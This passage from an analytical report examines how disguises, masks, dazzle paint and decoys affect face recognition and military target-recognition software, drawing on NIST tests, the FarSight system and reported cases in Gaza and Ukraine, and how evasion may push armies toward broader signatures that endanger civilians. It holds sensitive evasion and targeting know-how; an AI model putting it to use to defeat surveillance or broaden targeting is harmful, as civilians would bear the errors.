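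The follow-up also tested pairs in which both photographs showed a mask, and for most algorithms false matches became 10 to 100 times more common. A threshold meant to allow one false match in 100,000 comparisons would then allow one in 10,000 or even one in 1,000. This could matter in a war if an army builds its list from videos of fighters with covered faces and then scans a population in which many people cover theirs. Algorithms from two developers, Idemia and Pensees, kept their false match rates about constant, so a deployer could avoid the problem if it knew which algorithm to choose.

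These results come from one-to-one comparisons using computer-drawn masks on people who were mostly looking at the camera. Ngan and colleagues expected them to give only a first indication of how masks affect searches. The results suggest that a mask alone offers little protection from a good camera at close range, because about 19 out of 20 wearers still matched.

### Glasses, hair and make-up

The 2020 tests did not measure the effect of glasses, but Grother gives an anecdote about his own face. He put a 2004 portrait of himself into a database with 12 million other people and searched it with other photographs. In a version of the test from around 2023, algorithms ranked him first, with a high score, from a picture in which he wore sunglasses. In 2026 they did the same from a full profile. Three pictures remained difficult. One ranked him first but only as a weak match, a single algorithm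 ranked him 15th from another, and no algorithm put him in the top 50 from the third. This is one man's face and he was not trying to hide, but it shows that sunglasses alone can fail as a disguise.

The evidence on hair is weaker. Because the software crops and aligns the face, a new haircut should matter less than anything that covers the eyes or nose, and a thick beard probably works a little like a mask. Pararajasingham (2026), in *A Combined Feature-Based Framework for Disguise and Spoofing Detection*, tested five older, hand-designed methods on faces with changes such as accessories, facial hair and cosmetics. The best method got 35 of 37 images right (94.59 percent). The test was small and included no modern neural network, so it is weak evidence of how an army's software would perform.

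Make-up artists can change a face far more than ordinary cosmetics do by building it up with latex and silicone. For *Generalized Disguise Makeup Presentation Attack Detection Using an Attention-Guided Patch-Based Framework*, Taraghi, Aghaei and Moghaddam (2026) collected 853 pictures of 635 people in such disguises, mostly from the web and make-up artists' Instagram pages, and 719 pictures of undisguised people. They trained software to tell the two groups apart. It first processes the whole face to estimate which regions matter most, then analyses seven regions separately, such as the nose and each eye, and combines the results.

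The software's equal error rate was 9.76 percent, meaning that at one threshold it misses that share of disguised faces and wrongly flags the same share of natural ones. At the setting used for the other results, it missed 6.84 percent of the disguises and flagged 11.10 percent of the natural faces. At that rate, a crowd of 100,000 people without disguises would produce about 11,000 false alerts, so the software could not pick out disguised people in a street. It might be more useful at a checkpoint, where a guard can look closely at anyone it flags.

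The result may also be too optimistic. The disguised and natural pictures came partly from different sources, so the software may have learned differences in photographic style as well as in skin, although Taraghi and colleagues tried to prevent this. Blur, poor light and compression caused errors, and all three are common in drone video.

The experiment tested whether software can detect the make-up, not whether face recognition can still identify the person wearing it. It also found that an older tool for locating the eyes, nose and mouth failed on 78 of the 853 disguised faces (about 9 percent) and on 1 percent of the natural ones, so heavy make-up can disrupt recognition before any faces are compared. A newer tool located the features in every picture, so the wearer's advantage depends on how old the deployer's software is.

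### Faces from the air

Distance hides much of what a disguise would hide. Liu and colleagues treat 20 pixels of head height as the minimum for a visible face. With the drone camera from the earlier example, a head about 23 centimetres high covers 20 pixels at roughly 19 metres but only about four at 100 metres. To capture a visible face from further than about 19 metres, the drone needs a longer lens, which covers a much smaller area at a time.

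*Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes Gorgon Stare, an American system that flew over Iraq and Afghanistan. It combined 368 cameras and could watch a whole city from 7 kilometres up. Each pixel covered about 15 centimetres of ground, so a face would have filled about one pixel. Such a system can follow a person from house to house but can't recognise their face.

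Steep angles and moving air also make recognition harder. Hom and colleagues used long lenses to test recognition of cooperative people against a list of 48,000, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. Recognition was possible at 300 metres, even in very turbulent air, but was much less accurate at 650 metres and beyond. Eleven developers took part in the NIST programme, including Corsight, an Israeli company whose software the Israeli army has reportedly used in Gaza.

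In 2021 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, set up BRIAR (Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range), a programme that funds software that recognises people from up to 1,000 metres away and from drones as high as 400 metres. Since a face may be out of view or too small to recognise, developers also use body shape and gait, the way a person walks.

### Adding gait and body shape

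FarSight, the system that Liu and colleagues describe, is one result of BRIAR. It finds and follows each person in a video and sharpens the face if turbulence has blurred it. Three networks then produce vectors for face, gait and body shape, and the system scores each vector for similarity against the list. Another model estimates how good the view of the face is and weights the scores accordingly, so gait and shape count for more when the view is poor.

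The main test used lists of about 880 people each and 1,619 tracked appearances of 424 people, filmed from far away or from above. The table gives the share of listed people FarSight missed at a false alarm rate of 1 percent. Its last column gives the closed-set result, or how often the right person was among the 20 highest-ranked names.

| What the software compared | Missed, face visible | Missed, face unusable | In the top 20, face visible |
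|---|---|---|---|
| Face only | 57.1% | 82.5% | 80.0% |
| Gait only | 75.9% | 78.3% | 93.2% |
| Body shape only | 83.1% | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| All three | 44.9% | 69.3% | 95.5% |

The results in the bottom row depend heavily on the test. On the same videos, FarSight put the right person in the top 20 more than 95 percent of the time, but missed nearly 45 percent of listed people in open-set search, where it also had to ignore strangers. The gap was clearest for gait recognition, which beat face recognition at getting the right person into the top 20 but did much worse at open-set search, presumably because many people walk in similar ways. Gait can narrow a list to a few candidates but seldom identifies one person.

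Liu and colleagues also give results from NIST's own test, in which FarSight missed 32 percent and two commercial systems missed 53 and 66 percent, again with 1 percent false alarms. The 32 percent is not directly comparable with the 44.9 percent, because NIST's test used different stored pictures, including good mugshot-like images, and Hom and colleagues list gait and body shape as outside its scope. In both tests, the best systems missed between about a third and a half of the people on their lists, whereas NEC's algorithm missed fewer than one in 500 in good photographs. Both of FarSight's lists were also short, and a list of tens of thousands would need a higher threshold to keep false alarms at 1 percent, which would increase misses.

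In a separate test of face recognition, sharpening images with the complete method reduced misses only slightly, from 52.4 to 49.9 percent. Such software may also invent facial details, so the developers made recognition accuracy one of the goals in training theirs.

When the face was unusable, FarSight missed 69.3 percent of listed people instead of 44.9 percent. The "unusable" group includes faces that were too small or blurred as well as covered ones, so the figures don't isolate the effect of a mask. They do show that covering the face no longer hides a person completely, since the system still identified about three in ten. Liu and colleagues note that clothing affects both gait and apparent body shape, and walking speed affects gait. A long, loose cape would probably obscure both, and a person could also change the way they walk. Hom and colleagues, too, list evasion as out of scope,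 so NIST's programme did not test such tricks.

### The people who check the matches

Many systems leave the last step to a human reviewer. Grother writes that the software can return either a fixed number of candidates, eight in his example, or only those above a threshold. Under the first policy, the reviewer always gets eight candidates, even if the person in the picture is not on the list, and must be able to reject them all.

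Psychologists have long found that people recognise friends and relatives easily, even in poor pictures, but are much less reliable at matching photographs of strangers, which is what an analyst who has never met the wanted man must do. Liguori's (2026) *Benchmarking and Evaluation*, a summary of the meeting at which Grother spoke, lists "humans worse than algorithms" among the problems of face recognition, but it gives no figures and doesn't compare people with software on disguised faces. Taraghi and colleagues say that realistic disguise make-up is often hard even for humans to spot.

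A reviewer's task is also harder than an ordinary matching test, because the software has already picked out the people on the list who look most like the person in the picture, so most false alerts involve lookalikes. A reviewer who sees only the same blurred image as the software has no additional information to judge by.

People have some advantages over the software. They can correct it when it misplaces the eyes or nose under a mask, as Ngan and colleagues point out. They can also ask for another camera angle or consult somebody who knows the wanted man. Those checks add information that a second look at the same two pictures would not.

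### When almost nobody is wanted

In a hypothetical case, an army's cameras scan 100,000 people, 100 of whom are on its wanted list. The system misses 30 percent of the wanted people and falsely flags 1 percent of everyone else, which is close to FarSight's result in NIST's test. It produces 70 correct alerts and, from the other 99,900 people, 999 false ones.

Now the wanted people start to disguise themselves, and the system misses 60 percent of them. Nobody else changes anything.

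| | Without disguise | With disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted people found | 70 | 40 |
| Wanted people missed | 30 | 60 |
| False alerts | 999 | 999 |
| Share of alerts that name the right person | 6.5% | 3.8% |

With the disguises, there are about 25 false alerts for every correct one, up from 14, so each alert is less reliable. An analyst who trusts the alerts as much as before will misidentify people more often, and whether the army may attack the person named is a separate question.

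Suppose a reviewer then checks every alert, dismisses 90 percent of the false ones and wrongly dismisses 10 percent of the correct ones. This would be good performance, since the false alerts are for people who look like the targets. About 100 false alerts remain whether or not the targets are disguised, but disguise reduces the remaining correct alerts from 63 to 36. Nearly three-quarters of the alerts the reviewer confirms are then for the wrong person.

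The number of other people present affects the share of correct alerts more than the disguise does, as in the earlier comparison of a crowd and a trench. If the same 100 wanted people pass a checkpoint among only 900 others, about 89 percent of the alerts are correct without disguise and 82 percent with it.

If the same population were scanned every day, many of the 999 errors would fall on the same people each time. A civilian who resembles a man on the list will probably trigger an alert whenever he passes a camera, because neither his face nor the stored one has changed.

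## What has been observed in Gaza, Ukraine and other recent wars

The error rates given so far come from laboratories, government tests and invented examples. The wartime evidence consists of accounts by soldiers and witnesses, statements by the armies involved, and photographs on social media. A wartime case is direct evidence about evasion only if one side was using recognition software and the other was trying to defeat it. Most of the best-known cases meet only one of these conditions, and some meet neither.

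### Face recognition at the checkpoints in Gaza

In March 2024 Sheera Frenkel of The New York Times reported that the Israeli army was using face recognition on Palestinians in Gaza. She told Marketplace (*Facial recognition part of Israel's arsenal in Gaza war*, 2024) that Israeli intelligence officers, military officials and soldiers had confirmed the programme to her, although the government had not acknowledged it. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of her story, three security officials came forward because they thought the programme was a misuse of time and resources.

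After the attack of 7 October 2023, the Israeli army's intelligence Unit 8200 was ordered to draw up a "hit list" of Hamas members who had taken part. Its staff searched security camera footage and videos Hamas had posted. The army first used face recognition to look for Israeli hostages. Once the ground offensive began, it increasingly searched for anyone with ties to Hamas or other armed groups. Soldiers took cameras with the software into Gaza and set up checkpoints on roads people were using to flee the fighting.

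The army used software from Corsight, the Israeli company that also took part in NIST's video tests, and Google Photos, the free consumer app. Soldiers uploaded pictures of known people to Google Photos and searched for other pictures of the same faces. The Intercept's *Google Won’t Say Anything About Israel Using Its Photo Software* reports that an Israeli official told The New York Times that Google Photos worked better than any of the alternatives. When Frenkel asked her sources why the army kept using Corsight if it was less accurate, they said it was good enough. A Google spokesman told The Intercept that the app does not provide identities for unknown people, which is true of the app by itself, but in Gaza the army supplied the names.

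Other observers noticed the cameras before and after Frenkel's story. Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, a post by the Leiden University researcher Emelie Andersin, cites a United Nations report of 23 November 2023 that soldiers had ordered displaced Palestinians to undergo "what appears to be a facial recognition scan". It also cites Forensic Architecture, a research group that has identified permanent and temporary checkpoints in Gaza with remotely controlled cameras. ScheerPost's *Witnesses say the Israeli army is using facial recognition technology* (2024) reports the account of Hiba al-Fram, who fled during the army's later operation in Jabalia. She described a scan of her face and eyes, and said that soldiers arrested more than 100 men in front of her. Witness accounts like hers can't establish whether the software caused an arrest.

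The newest reports concern a third company, Amazon. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*, The Guardian reported in November 2026, citing leaked documents and military sources, that the Israeli army had sent 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's cloud service in early 2024. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* calls the documents alleged and says the purpose was to analyse the photographs with Amazon's face recognition technology. An upload on this scale would show how widely the army wanted to search, but not that soldiers in the field acted on the results.

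### Partly hidden faces

Corsight claims on its website that its software accurately recognizes people when less than half of a face is visible, according to The Jerusalem Post, and the company's president wrote on LinkedIn that it works from "extreme angles, even from drones, darkness, poor quality". The claim about half a face is believable at close range, since the best algorithms in NIST's 2020 test still matched about 95 percent of faces behind the largest masks. The claim about drones is harder to accept, because FarSight, the research system built for such footage, missed 57 percent of the people on its list when it relied on the face alone, even though their faces were visible.

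Frenkel makes a similar point about Google Photos, which can find her daughter in photos that show only part of the girl's face. But a family album contains few strangers whom the app could mistake for the girl, unlike Gaza's population of about two million.

Nobody has reported how often people got past the cameras in disguise, or whether anyone tried. At the checkpoint Frenkel describes, soldiers made people walk almost in single file and turn to face the tanks, which left little opportunity to keep a face covered. False matches are also more likely to be reported than missed ones, because a man whom the software wrongly flags can later tell a reporter, while soldiers never learn about a man it fails to recognise.

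### The detention of Mosab Abu Toha

The programme's best-known error is the detention of the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha. Soldiers picked him out at a checkpoint as he was trying to leave Gaza with his family. He says they knew his full name before he spoke. They held him for two days, and he says they beat him. They then returned him to Gaza without charge and told him it had been a "mistake".

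L'Orient Today's *Israel is using facial recognition in Gaza* (2024) presents Abu Toha's detention as a misidentification by the software, but in Frenkel's account the mistake was in the intelligence that had put him on the list, which consisted of one person naming him in one interrogation. The army's statement fits her account. In it, the army said soldiers had taken him for questioning because of intelligence about contacts between several civilians and armed organisations, and did not mention a mistaken face match.

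If Frenkel is right, the software correctly matched a face to a name on a list. A more accurate algorithm would have made the arrest more certain. A disguise good enough to fool the cameras would have spared an innocent man two days of interrogation. Civilians whose names are wrongly on a list have just as much reason to hide their faces as fighters do, although evasion is usually discussed as something that fighters do.

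False matches seem to have happened too. Andersin cites whistleblowers who said that the system had flagged civilians as wanted Hamas militants, which led to wrongful arrests. Frenkel puts the error rate of such software at between 1 and 10 percent, depending on the program. Without the match threshold and the length of the watchlist, we can't tell from that range how many of the people soldiers stopped were misidentified.

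These accounts concern arrests and interrogations. Andersin discusses what would follow if face matches fed into Lavender, the Israeli system that reportedly scored Palestinians for likely membership of armed groups, but she treats that link only as a possibility. No air strike in Gaza has therefore been publicly traced to a mistaken face match or a disguised face.

### Three hostages and a white cloth

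The clearest case of soldiers killing civilians because they feared deception involved no reported use of AI. On 15 December 2023, Israeli troops in Shejaiya, a district of Gaza City, shot dead three Israeli hostages, Yotam Haim, Samer Talalka and Alon Shamriz, who had escaped their captors. According to the Israeli army's account, the men came out of a building shirtless, one of them carrying a stick with a white cloth on it. A soldier felt threatened, declared them terrorists and opened fire. Two died at once. The third fled back inside, wounded, and soldiers heard a call for help in Hebrew. A commander ordered the troops to stop firing. When the man came out again, soldiers who had not heard the order over the noise of a tank killed him.

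The army's inquiry found that soldiers had heard cries for help in Hebrew from a building in the area five days before the shooting and had taken the cries for an attempt to lure them into an ambush. It also found that, the day before the shooting, a drone had filmed signs asking for help and mentioning three hostages. The troops suspected that the building was rigged with explosives.

The three men had done all they could to make themselves recognisable. The drone's camera had recorded a truthful message, but the soldiers who learned of it took it for bait. A white cloth normally signals that someone wants to surrender or talk, but it is effective only if soldiers believe it. Troops who have come to expect tricks may discount the signals available to a person in danger.

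This matters for the common proposal that a human should check what the software reports. A reviewer can trust the machine too much, which is called automation bias, but can also err through too much suspicion, as the soldiers in Shejaiya did. The killings do not show how recognition software behaves when somebody tries to fool it, because no report describes any such software in the soldiers' decision, and the victims were not hiding.

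### Striped trucks on Ukrainian roads

In Ukraine, one form of evasion seems to be aimed at software. In late May 2026, photographs of Russian military trucks with vivid white markings began to spread on social media. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two patterns on heavy Ural and KAMAZ trucks, roughly straight zebra stripes and leaf-like swirls. The paint covers most of the outside, including the wheels and tyres. The pictures appeared as Ukraine was expanding its medium-range drone strikes on supply routes far behind the front (Euromaidan Press, *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI*, 2026).

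The paint's purpose is inferred, though the inference is strong. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 article, quotes Russian bloggers who say the paint is meant to confuse enemy drones' guidance. One of them names the Hornet, an American-made drone that uses AI-assisted targeting in the last phase of its flight. James Patton Rogers, a drone warfare expert at Cornell University, calls this explanation almost certain.

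The technique takes its name from the dazzle paint that the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised for ships in 1917. Its bold shapes made it hard for submarine crews to read details such as the height of a ship's masts, which they used to estimate its speed and heading. The paint was not meant to hide the ship, whereas on a truck it is meant to keep the software from recognising the vehicle at all.

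Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas explains in *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (UT Austin Radionavigation Lab, 2026) that the paint makes a truck "out of distribution", or unlike the images the AI was trained on. The cardboard box worked for the Marines in the same way. Branka Marijan of Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute, gave France 24 much the same explanation.

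Nobody has shown that the designers of the stripes computed them to fool a model, so they may not be an adversarial pattern in the strict sense. In laboratory tests on clothing, random camouflage fooled a detector far less often than computed designs did, which gives some reason to expect less from the stripes if they were not computed. Those tests involved people in muted colours, so they are only a loose guide to a truck in white stripes.

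### How long the paint could work

One reason experts doubt the paint works is that Ukrainian drones reportedly combine ordinary cameras with thermal ones, and Marijan points out that stripes do not change the heat of an engine. If a drone detects vehicles mainly by their thermal image, the paint offers very little protection. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, is less categorical in the institute's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026). He says much depends on how a drone combines the two kinds of camera, and on whether the paint itself reduces the heat signature or is used with thermal camouflage.

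Human operators also make the paint less useful to the Russians. Newdick observes that in many AI-assisted drones a person still takes part in all critical decisions, and a striped truck is far more conspicuous to a person than a green one. The paint therefore helps only when people are unlikely to be watching, such as when a drone searches for targets by itself. It is unclear how often that happens. UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) stated in July that remote human operators still flew battlefield drones, but predicted that AI would take over more of the work.

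The paint also stops working once the software has learned to recognize it. Humphreys expects any particular paint job to work only briefly, though he estimates that retraining the classifier would take thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles. A few dozen photographs from social media would be far too few. Newdick notes that developers can train such software rapidly in a digital environment, so they can make up some of the shortfall with artificial images.

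Russia could respond by changing the pattern. A new design takes some paint and an afternoon, while each one may force Ukrainian programmers to collect images and retrain their software. According to Newdick, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, raised a similar worry in 2024 that programmers could spend inordinate amounts of time on each new pattern and gain very little when another one arrived. Even though a single design works only briefly, the method as a whole could last longer if retraining teaches the software to recognise one set of stripes rather than to ignore surface paint in general.

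From about August 2023, Russia covered parked bombers with car tyres, apparently to confuse missiles and drones that compare the view below them with a stored image. Moore said that many computer vision models have difficulty identifying a plane with tyres on its wings. Her remark supports the idea that the tyres can fool software, but it doesn't establish that they ever caused a Ukrainian missile to miss a bomber.

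Battlefield reports also leave open whether the zebra stripes painted on Russian vehicles fool AI target recognition. Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said on 3 June that his side would hit "these zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as", according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). He was speaking as an officer of an army at war, days after the first photographs appeared. A crew that steers its drone by eye could also hit the vehicles even if the paint fooled every classifier. A Russian military blogger thought it unlikely that breaking up a truck's outline would affect modern algorithms, but added that only combat experience would tell. His view is still a guess, though it deserves a little more weight because it runs against his own side's interest.

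### Teaching drones to look for stripes

Newdick suggests that developers could retrain a drone to hunt for the pattern, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like it and any vehicle wearing it would be presumed hostile. The pattern would then make a vehicle easier to identify as a target than the original green paint did.

Marijan warns that a system trained too heavily on one pattern could also flag civilian vehicles with similar logos or buildings with similar printing. Newdick's argument is strongest near the front, where few civilian vehicles drive. But the trucks in question use roads far behind the front, where the drones also pass over delivery vans, buses and fuel tankers with all kinds of markings.

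The danger depends on what the software learns. Few civilian vehicles will match if it requires a heavy truck with stripes from the wheels to the roof, but many more will if it learns that strong black-and-white contrast is enough. Marijan is predicting a possible response, and neither she nor Newdick reports that Ukraine has retrained its drones this way or that one has hit a civilian vehicle as a result.

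### Decoys that look armed on radar

Russia also uses false targets as a form of evasion. Since 2024 it has launched unarmed decoys at Ukraine alongside its armed Shahed and Geran drones. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes two types, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Both carry a Luneburg lens, a ball of layered material that focuses radar waves and sends them back towards the radar, which gives a small, light object a strong echo. On the defender's screen, the decoy looks enough like an armed drone to count as a threat. Maurin cites media reports that decoys made up half of the swarms.

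The decoys are mainly meant to make the defender spend more than the attacker. A decoy costs less than 10,000 dollars, while a Western surface-to-air interceptor costs from several hundred thousand to several million. A defender who fires a 500,000-dollar missile at a decoy spends at least 50 times as much as the attacker did. Ukraine has responded with cheaper interceptors such as the Sting, which costs about 2,500 dollars, possibly less than the decoy it brings down. Ukraine also makes its own long-range decoy, the Spectr, to wear down Russian air defences.

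Decoys of this kind show that false signals can work on a large scale, but not that they fooled AI. The lens changes the radar echo, which would mislead a human operator or a simple radar display as easily as a trained model. Maurin believes armies should aim their deceptions at the whole automated chain of sensing and classification, but he calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result" and adds that not every targeting chain is automated. He also expects a system trained on confirmed examples to learn to label a known fake. His admission is more credible because he runs a company that develops decoys and so has a commercial interest in the idea.

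Maurin did observe a deception of people. On the night of 5 January 2025, he made a fake radio call from a command post in Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine. His side did not know who held a trench that its men were due to occupy the next day, but it knew the Russians were listening. He pretended to be in the trench and asked for help. Two minutes later, through a drone's thermal camera, he watched two soldiers come out of a bunker and search the trench, with a third, unarmed person who was apparently their prisoner.

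The trick revealed that the Russians held the trench, but it also brought the apparent prisoner into the open under an enemy drone. The law protects prisoners from attack, but on a thermal camera he appeared as a white silhouette like the others. Maurin's team could tell that he was unarmed, whereas a drone that attacked every person it detected in the trench would have treated all three alike.

### Soldiers in civilian clothes

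Russia and Ukraine each accuse the other of dressing soldiers as civilians. The accusation helps whichever side makes it, because it discredits the enemy and offers an excuse for attacking people who look like civilians.

The Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal's *Уже почали соромитись своєї форми* (2026) quotes the military commentator Ivan Tymochko, who says that Russian soldiers in occupied areas, including the city of Donetsk, dress as civilians to avoid Ukrainian drone strikes. He says that they also disguise equipment and that these disguises make the work of Ukrainian units harder. The outlet adds that Russia began moving fuel and other military supplies to the front in civilian vehicles after Ukrainian strikes on supply routes.

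*Солдаты ВСУ маскируются под гражданских и ездят на велосипедах за провизией* (2026), a story from the Russian state broadcaster RT, quotes a Russian artillery chief with the call sign Amur. He says that Ukrainian soldiers near Krasnyi Lyman put on shorts and ordinary summer clothes and ride bicycles to fetch petrol, food and water. In some cases, he says, the artillery fired and the "civilians" then took out weapons and began to shoot, which showed that they were soldiers.

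By Amur's account, the proof in those cases came after the shelling. He says his side works out who the disguised soldiers are but does not explain how, and he does not mention the cyclists who did not shoot back. Even if every incident he describes took place, his account does not show how many of the people under fire were civilians.

Neither story mentions AI, and Amur does not mention drones. The disguise could fool a person as well as software, since civilian clothes can mislead even a pilot with a clear video picture. Thermal capes and striped paint interfere with the sensor or the model, while civilian clothes make the wearer look like someone the law protects.

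If 24 Kanal is right about the supply vehicles, the same Ukrainian drone campaign has led to two kinds of disguise for Russian trucks. Some now look like no other vehicle on the road, while others look like vehicles that drone crews should not attack. The second disguise is more dangerous to bystanders because a crew that knows about it has reason to suspect every tanker. Neither the Ukrainian nor the Russian account contains evidence that a crew acted on such a suspicion.

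### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Palantir's Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system, had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials blame the deaths at the school on outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and overreliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

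None of these explanations involves disguise, so better detection of disguises would not have prevented the attack in Minab or Abu Toha's detention. If the press reports are right, the Minab attack went wrong because the information about the building was out of date. Abu Toha's detention had far milder consequences but a similar cause, since the records were wrong before any sensor was used.

Minab also shows the need for caution in assigning blame. An army that strikes civilians may be tempted to say that enemy deception made the mistake unavoidable. This may sometimes be true, but the claim needs evidence that deception affected that particular decision. Evidence that the enemy uses deception elsewhere is not enough.

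### Why battlefield reports don't isolate the effect

The striped trucks come closest to a real test, since they probably involved both targeting software and a deliberate attempt to defeat it. But the number of burnt trucks would not be enough to tell whether the paint worked. In a hypothetical case, 100 plain and 100 striped trucks use the same road, and Ukraine attacks with some drones that find targets by software and others that people steer throughout.

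| | Plain trucks | Striped trucks |
|---|---|---|
| On the road | 100 | 100 |
| Destroyed by drones that find targets with software | 20 | 5 |
| Destroyed by drones that people steer throughout | 20 | 30 |
| All losses | 40 | 35 |

The paint has cut the software's successes by three-quarters, but striped trucks are easier for people to see, and people have made up most of the difference. The two groups therefore lose almost the same number of trucks, and a commander could fairly say that stripes do not stop his drones. To separate the two effects, an analyst would need to know how the drone found each truck, which sensor it used, and how many trucks of each kind passed without being attacked. The armies may hold such records, but they have strong reasons to keep them secret.

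Published combat video is weak evidence of how well automated target recognition handles camouflage. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, reviewed footage of the Lancet-3, a Russian attack drone with some automated target recognition, and saw it hit artillery and rocket launchers but not go after camouflaged targets. The software may have failed to find such targets, Russia may have withheld the footage, or crews may never have sent the drone against them. In February 2024, Western experts questioned how automated the Lancet-3 was and whether it could reliably recognise objects, so even its successes may owe more to its operators than to the software.

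Harm to civilians is even harder to attribute. To show that the response to striped paint endangered civilian drivers, an investigator would need to establish that Ukraine changed its software or its instructions to crews because of the paint, and that this change, rather than an increase in the number of drones, led to more strikes on civilian vehicles. No published account of the striped trucks contains evidence for either claim.

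## Whether evasion leads to broader target signatures

The most worrying response to evasion is a broader signature, one that matches more people. The argument that evasion pushes armies in this direction goes like this:

1. Evasion lowers the share of fighters that a narrow signature catches.
2. The deployer wants that share back.
3. The cheap ways to get it back are a lower threshold, or features that are harder to hide, such as movement, place, vehicle, body heat or phone use.
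4. Civilians share these features.
5. The system therefore flags more civilians.

In a hypothetical example, an army watches a town where 100 fighters live among 900 civilians. It first uses a narrow target signature, a visible rifle or ammunition vest. When the fighters start hiding both, the army switches to a broad signature that covers anyone out after dark near certain buildings.

| | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of flags that are fighters |
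|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow signature, before evasion | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| Narrow signature, after evasion | 45 | 9 | 83% |
| Broad signature, after evasion | 90 | 90 | 50% |

Evasion halves the number of fighters flagged and adds no civilians. The army's change of signature then adds 81 civilians, or 1.8 for every fighter it recovers. A commander who counts only the fighters found would think the system was working as it had before.

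### Whether the army notices, and how much it cares

For evasion to lead to broader signatures, it would first have to make systems miss their targets. Laboratory tests support this step well for person detectors, since printed clothing hid its wearers in most frames. There is much less evidence from war, because armies don't publish how many fighters their systems miss. Whether evasion works also depends on the signature, since a printed shirt doesn't hide its wearer from a system that uses phone records.

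The second step assumes the army knows it is failing to flag some fighters. In the example, the number of flags falls from 99 to 54. It would fall by about as much if half the fighters had left town, and an army that believed they had would see no reason to change anything. It might discover its mistake only when people it had never flagged started shooting at it.

Even an army that knows it is missing fighters may decide that finding them doesn't justify flagging more civilians. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) models a defender who has to tell attackers from harmless people while the attackers choose their behaviour to avoid detection. The defender's losses include false alarms, which weigh more heavily when most people are harmless. In the town, counting losses this way favours the broad signature only if the army values finding one fighter more than 1.8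 times as much as it values not flagging one civilian. An army that values the two equally keeps the narrow signature and misses those fighters.

An army that gives civilians almost no weight, by contrast, would probably have added the broad signature before anyone hid a rifle, because the narrow one was already missing ten fighters. Evasion therefore makes the most difference to armies between those extremes.

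### Other ways to recover the missing fighters

The third step is the weakest, since an army has several alternatives to a broader signature. It can retrain the software on the fighters' new appearance, which works best when the disguise looks like nothing else. For this reason, experts expect the zebra paint on Russian trucks to work only briefly. A late-2024 Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, describes a similar case in Gaza, where an Israeli algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to conceal places where it had dug to bury rockets. The fabric itself became the signature, and a fairly narrow one if few other people in Gaza laid it on the ground.

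Retraining a detector on disguised soldiers goes wrong when they look like ordinary civilians. The Russian artillery chief who described Ukrainian soldiers in shorts on bicycles could, in principle, have had a detector trained on pictures of them, but it would have learned to flag people in shorts on bicycles. Retraining here would broaden the target signature, though the engineers might not think of it that way.

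Combining sensors can also narrow or widen a signature. Suppose the army in the example adds a second sensor that flags 90 percent of fighters and 10 percent of civilians, with errors independent of the first sensor's. If the system flags everyone whom either the narrow signature or the second sensor picks out, it finds about 95 fighters and 98 civilians. If it requires both, it finds about 40 fighters and one civilian. The army could instead use the broad signature first and then the second sensor as a check, which leaves 81 fighters and 9 civilians, nearly as good a result as before the fighters hid their rifles.

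This result depends on the two sensors making unrelated errors, which is hard to achieve. If the broad signature is "out after dark" and the second sensor is a thermal camera, a farmer checking his pump will look as warm as a fighter, and the thermal image will seem to support the mistake. A second sensor helps most when it measures a different kind of trait. For example, the FarSight system missed fewer people using face, gait and body shape together than with the face alone, at the same rate of false alarms.

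Closer human checks can catch false positives, as a good second sensor can. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf separates the stages at which these checks can work. People can question the legal category that the software searches for, the classification of a particular person, and the identification or location of that person before an attack. A broad signature is a fault in the first stage, so an analyst who carefully confirms that the man in the video is the man on the list won't correct it.

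Finally, the army can withdraw the system, either altogether or only for doubtful cases. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) takes a model in which people manipulate their features and adds the option for the classifier to decline to decide when it lacks confidence. The designer can always choose never to use this option, so in theory it can't make the designer worse off. In a war, though, someone has to either examine the cases the software declines or let them go. The option protects civilians only if the army doesn't treat "undecided" as permission to fire.

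All these alternatives require more time and resources than moving a threshold, which takes seconds. Retraining needs new labelled images, a second sensor may need new drones, and human checks need analysts and time. An army in a hurry may therefore broaden its target signatures first and improve the system later, and in the meantime it may attack some of the people the system wrongly flagged.

### Models of opponents who adapt

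In computer science, the study of how people adapt to a classifier is called strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (2015) models this as a game between a "Jury" and a "Contestant". The Jury publishes a classifier, and the Contestant then changes his features to get a better result, though the changes themselves reduce his payoff. The Jury aims to classify people correctly according to their original features.

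In a simple version of the game, a person has a score *x*, the system flags scores of *t* or more, avoiding a flag is worth *B*, and lowering the score costs *c* per point. It pays to hide only if

*c*(*x* − *t*) < *B*, or *x* < *t* + *B*/*c*

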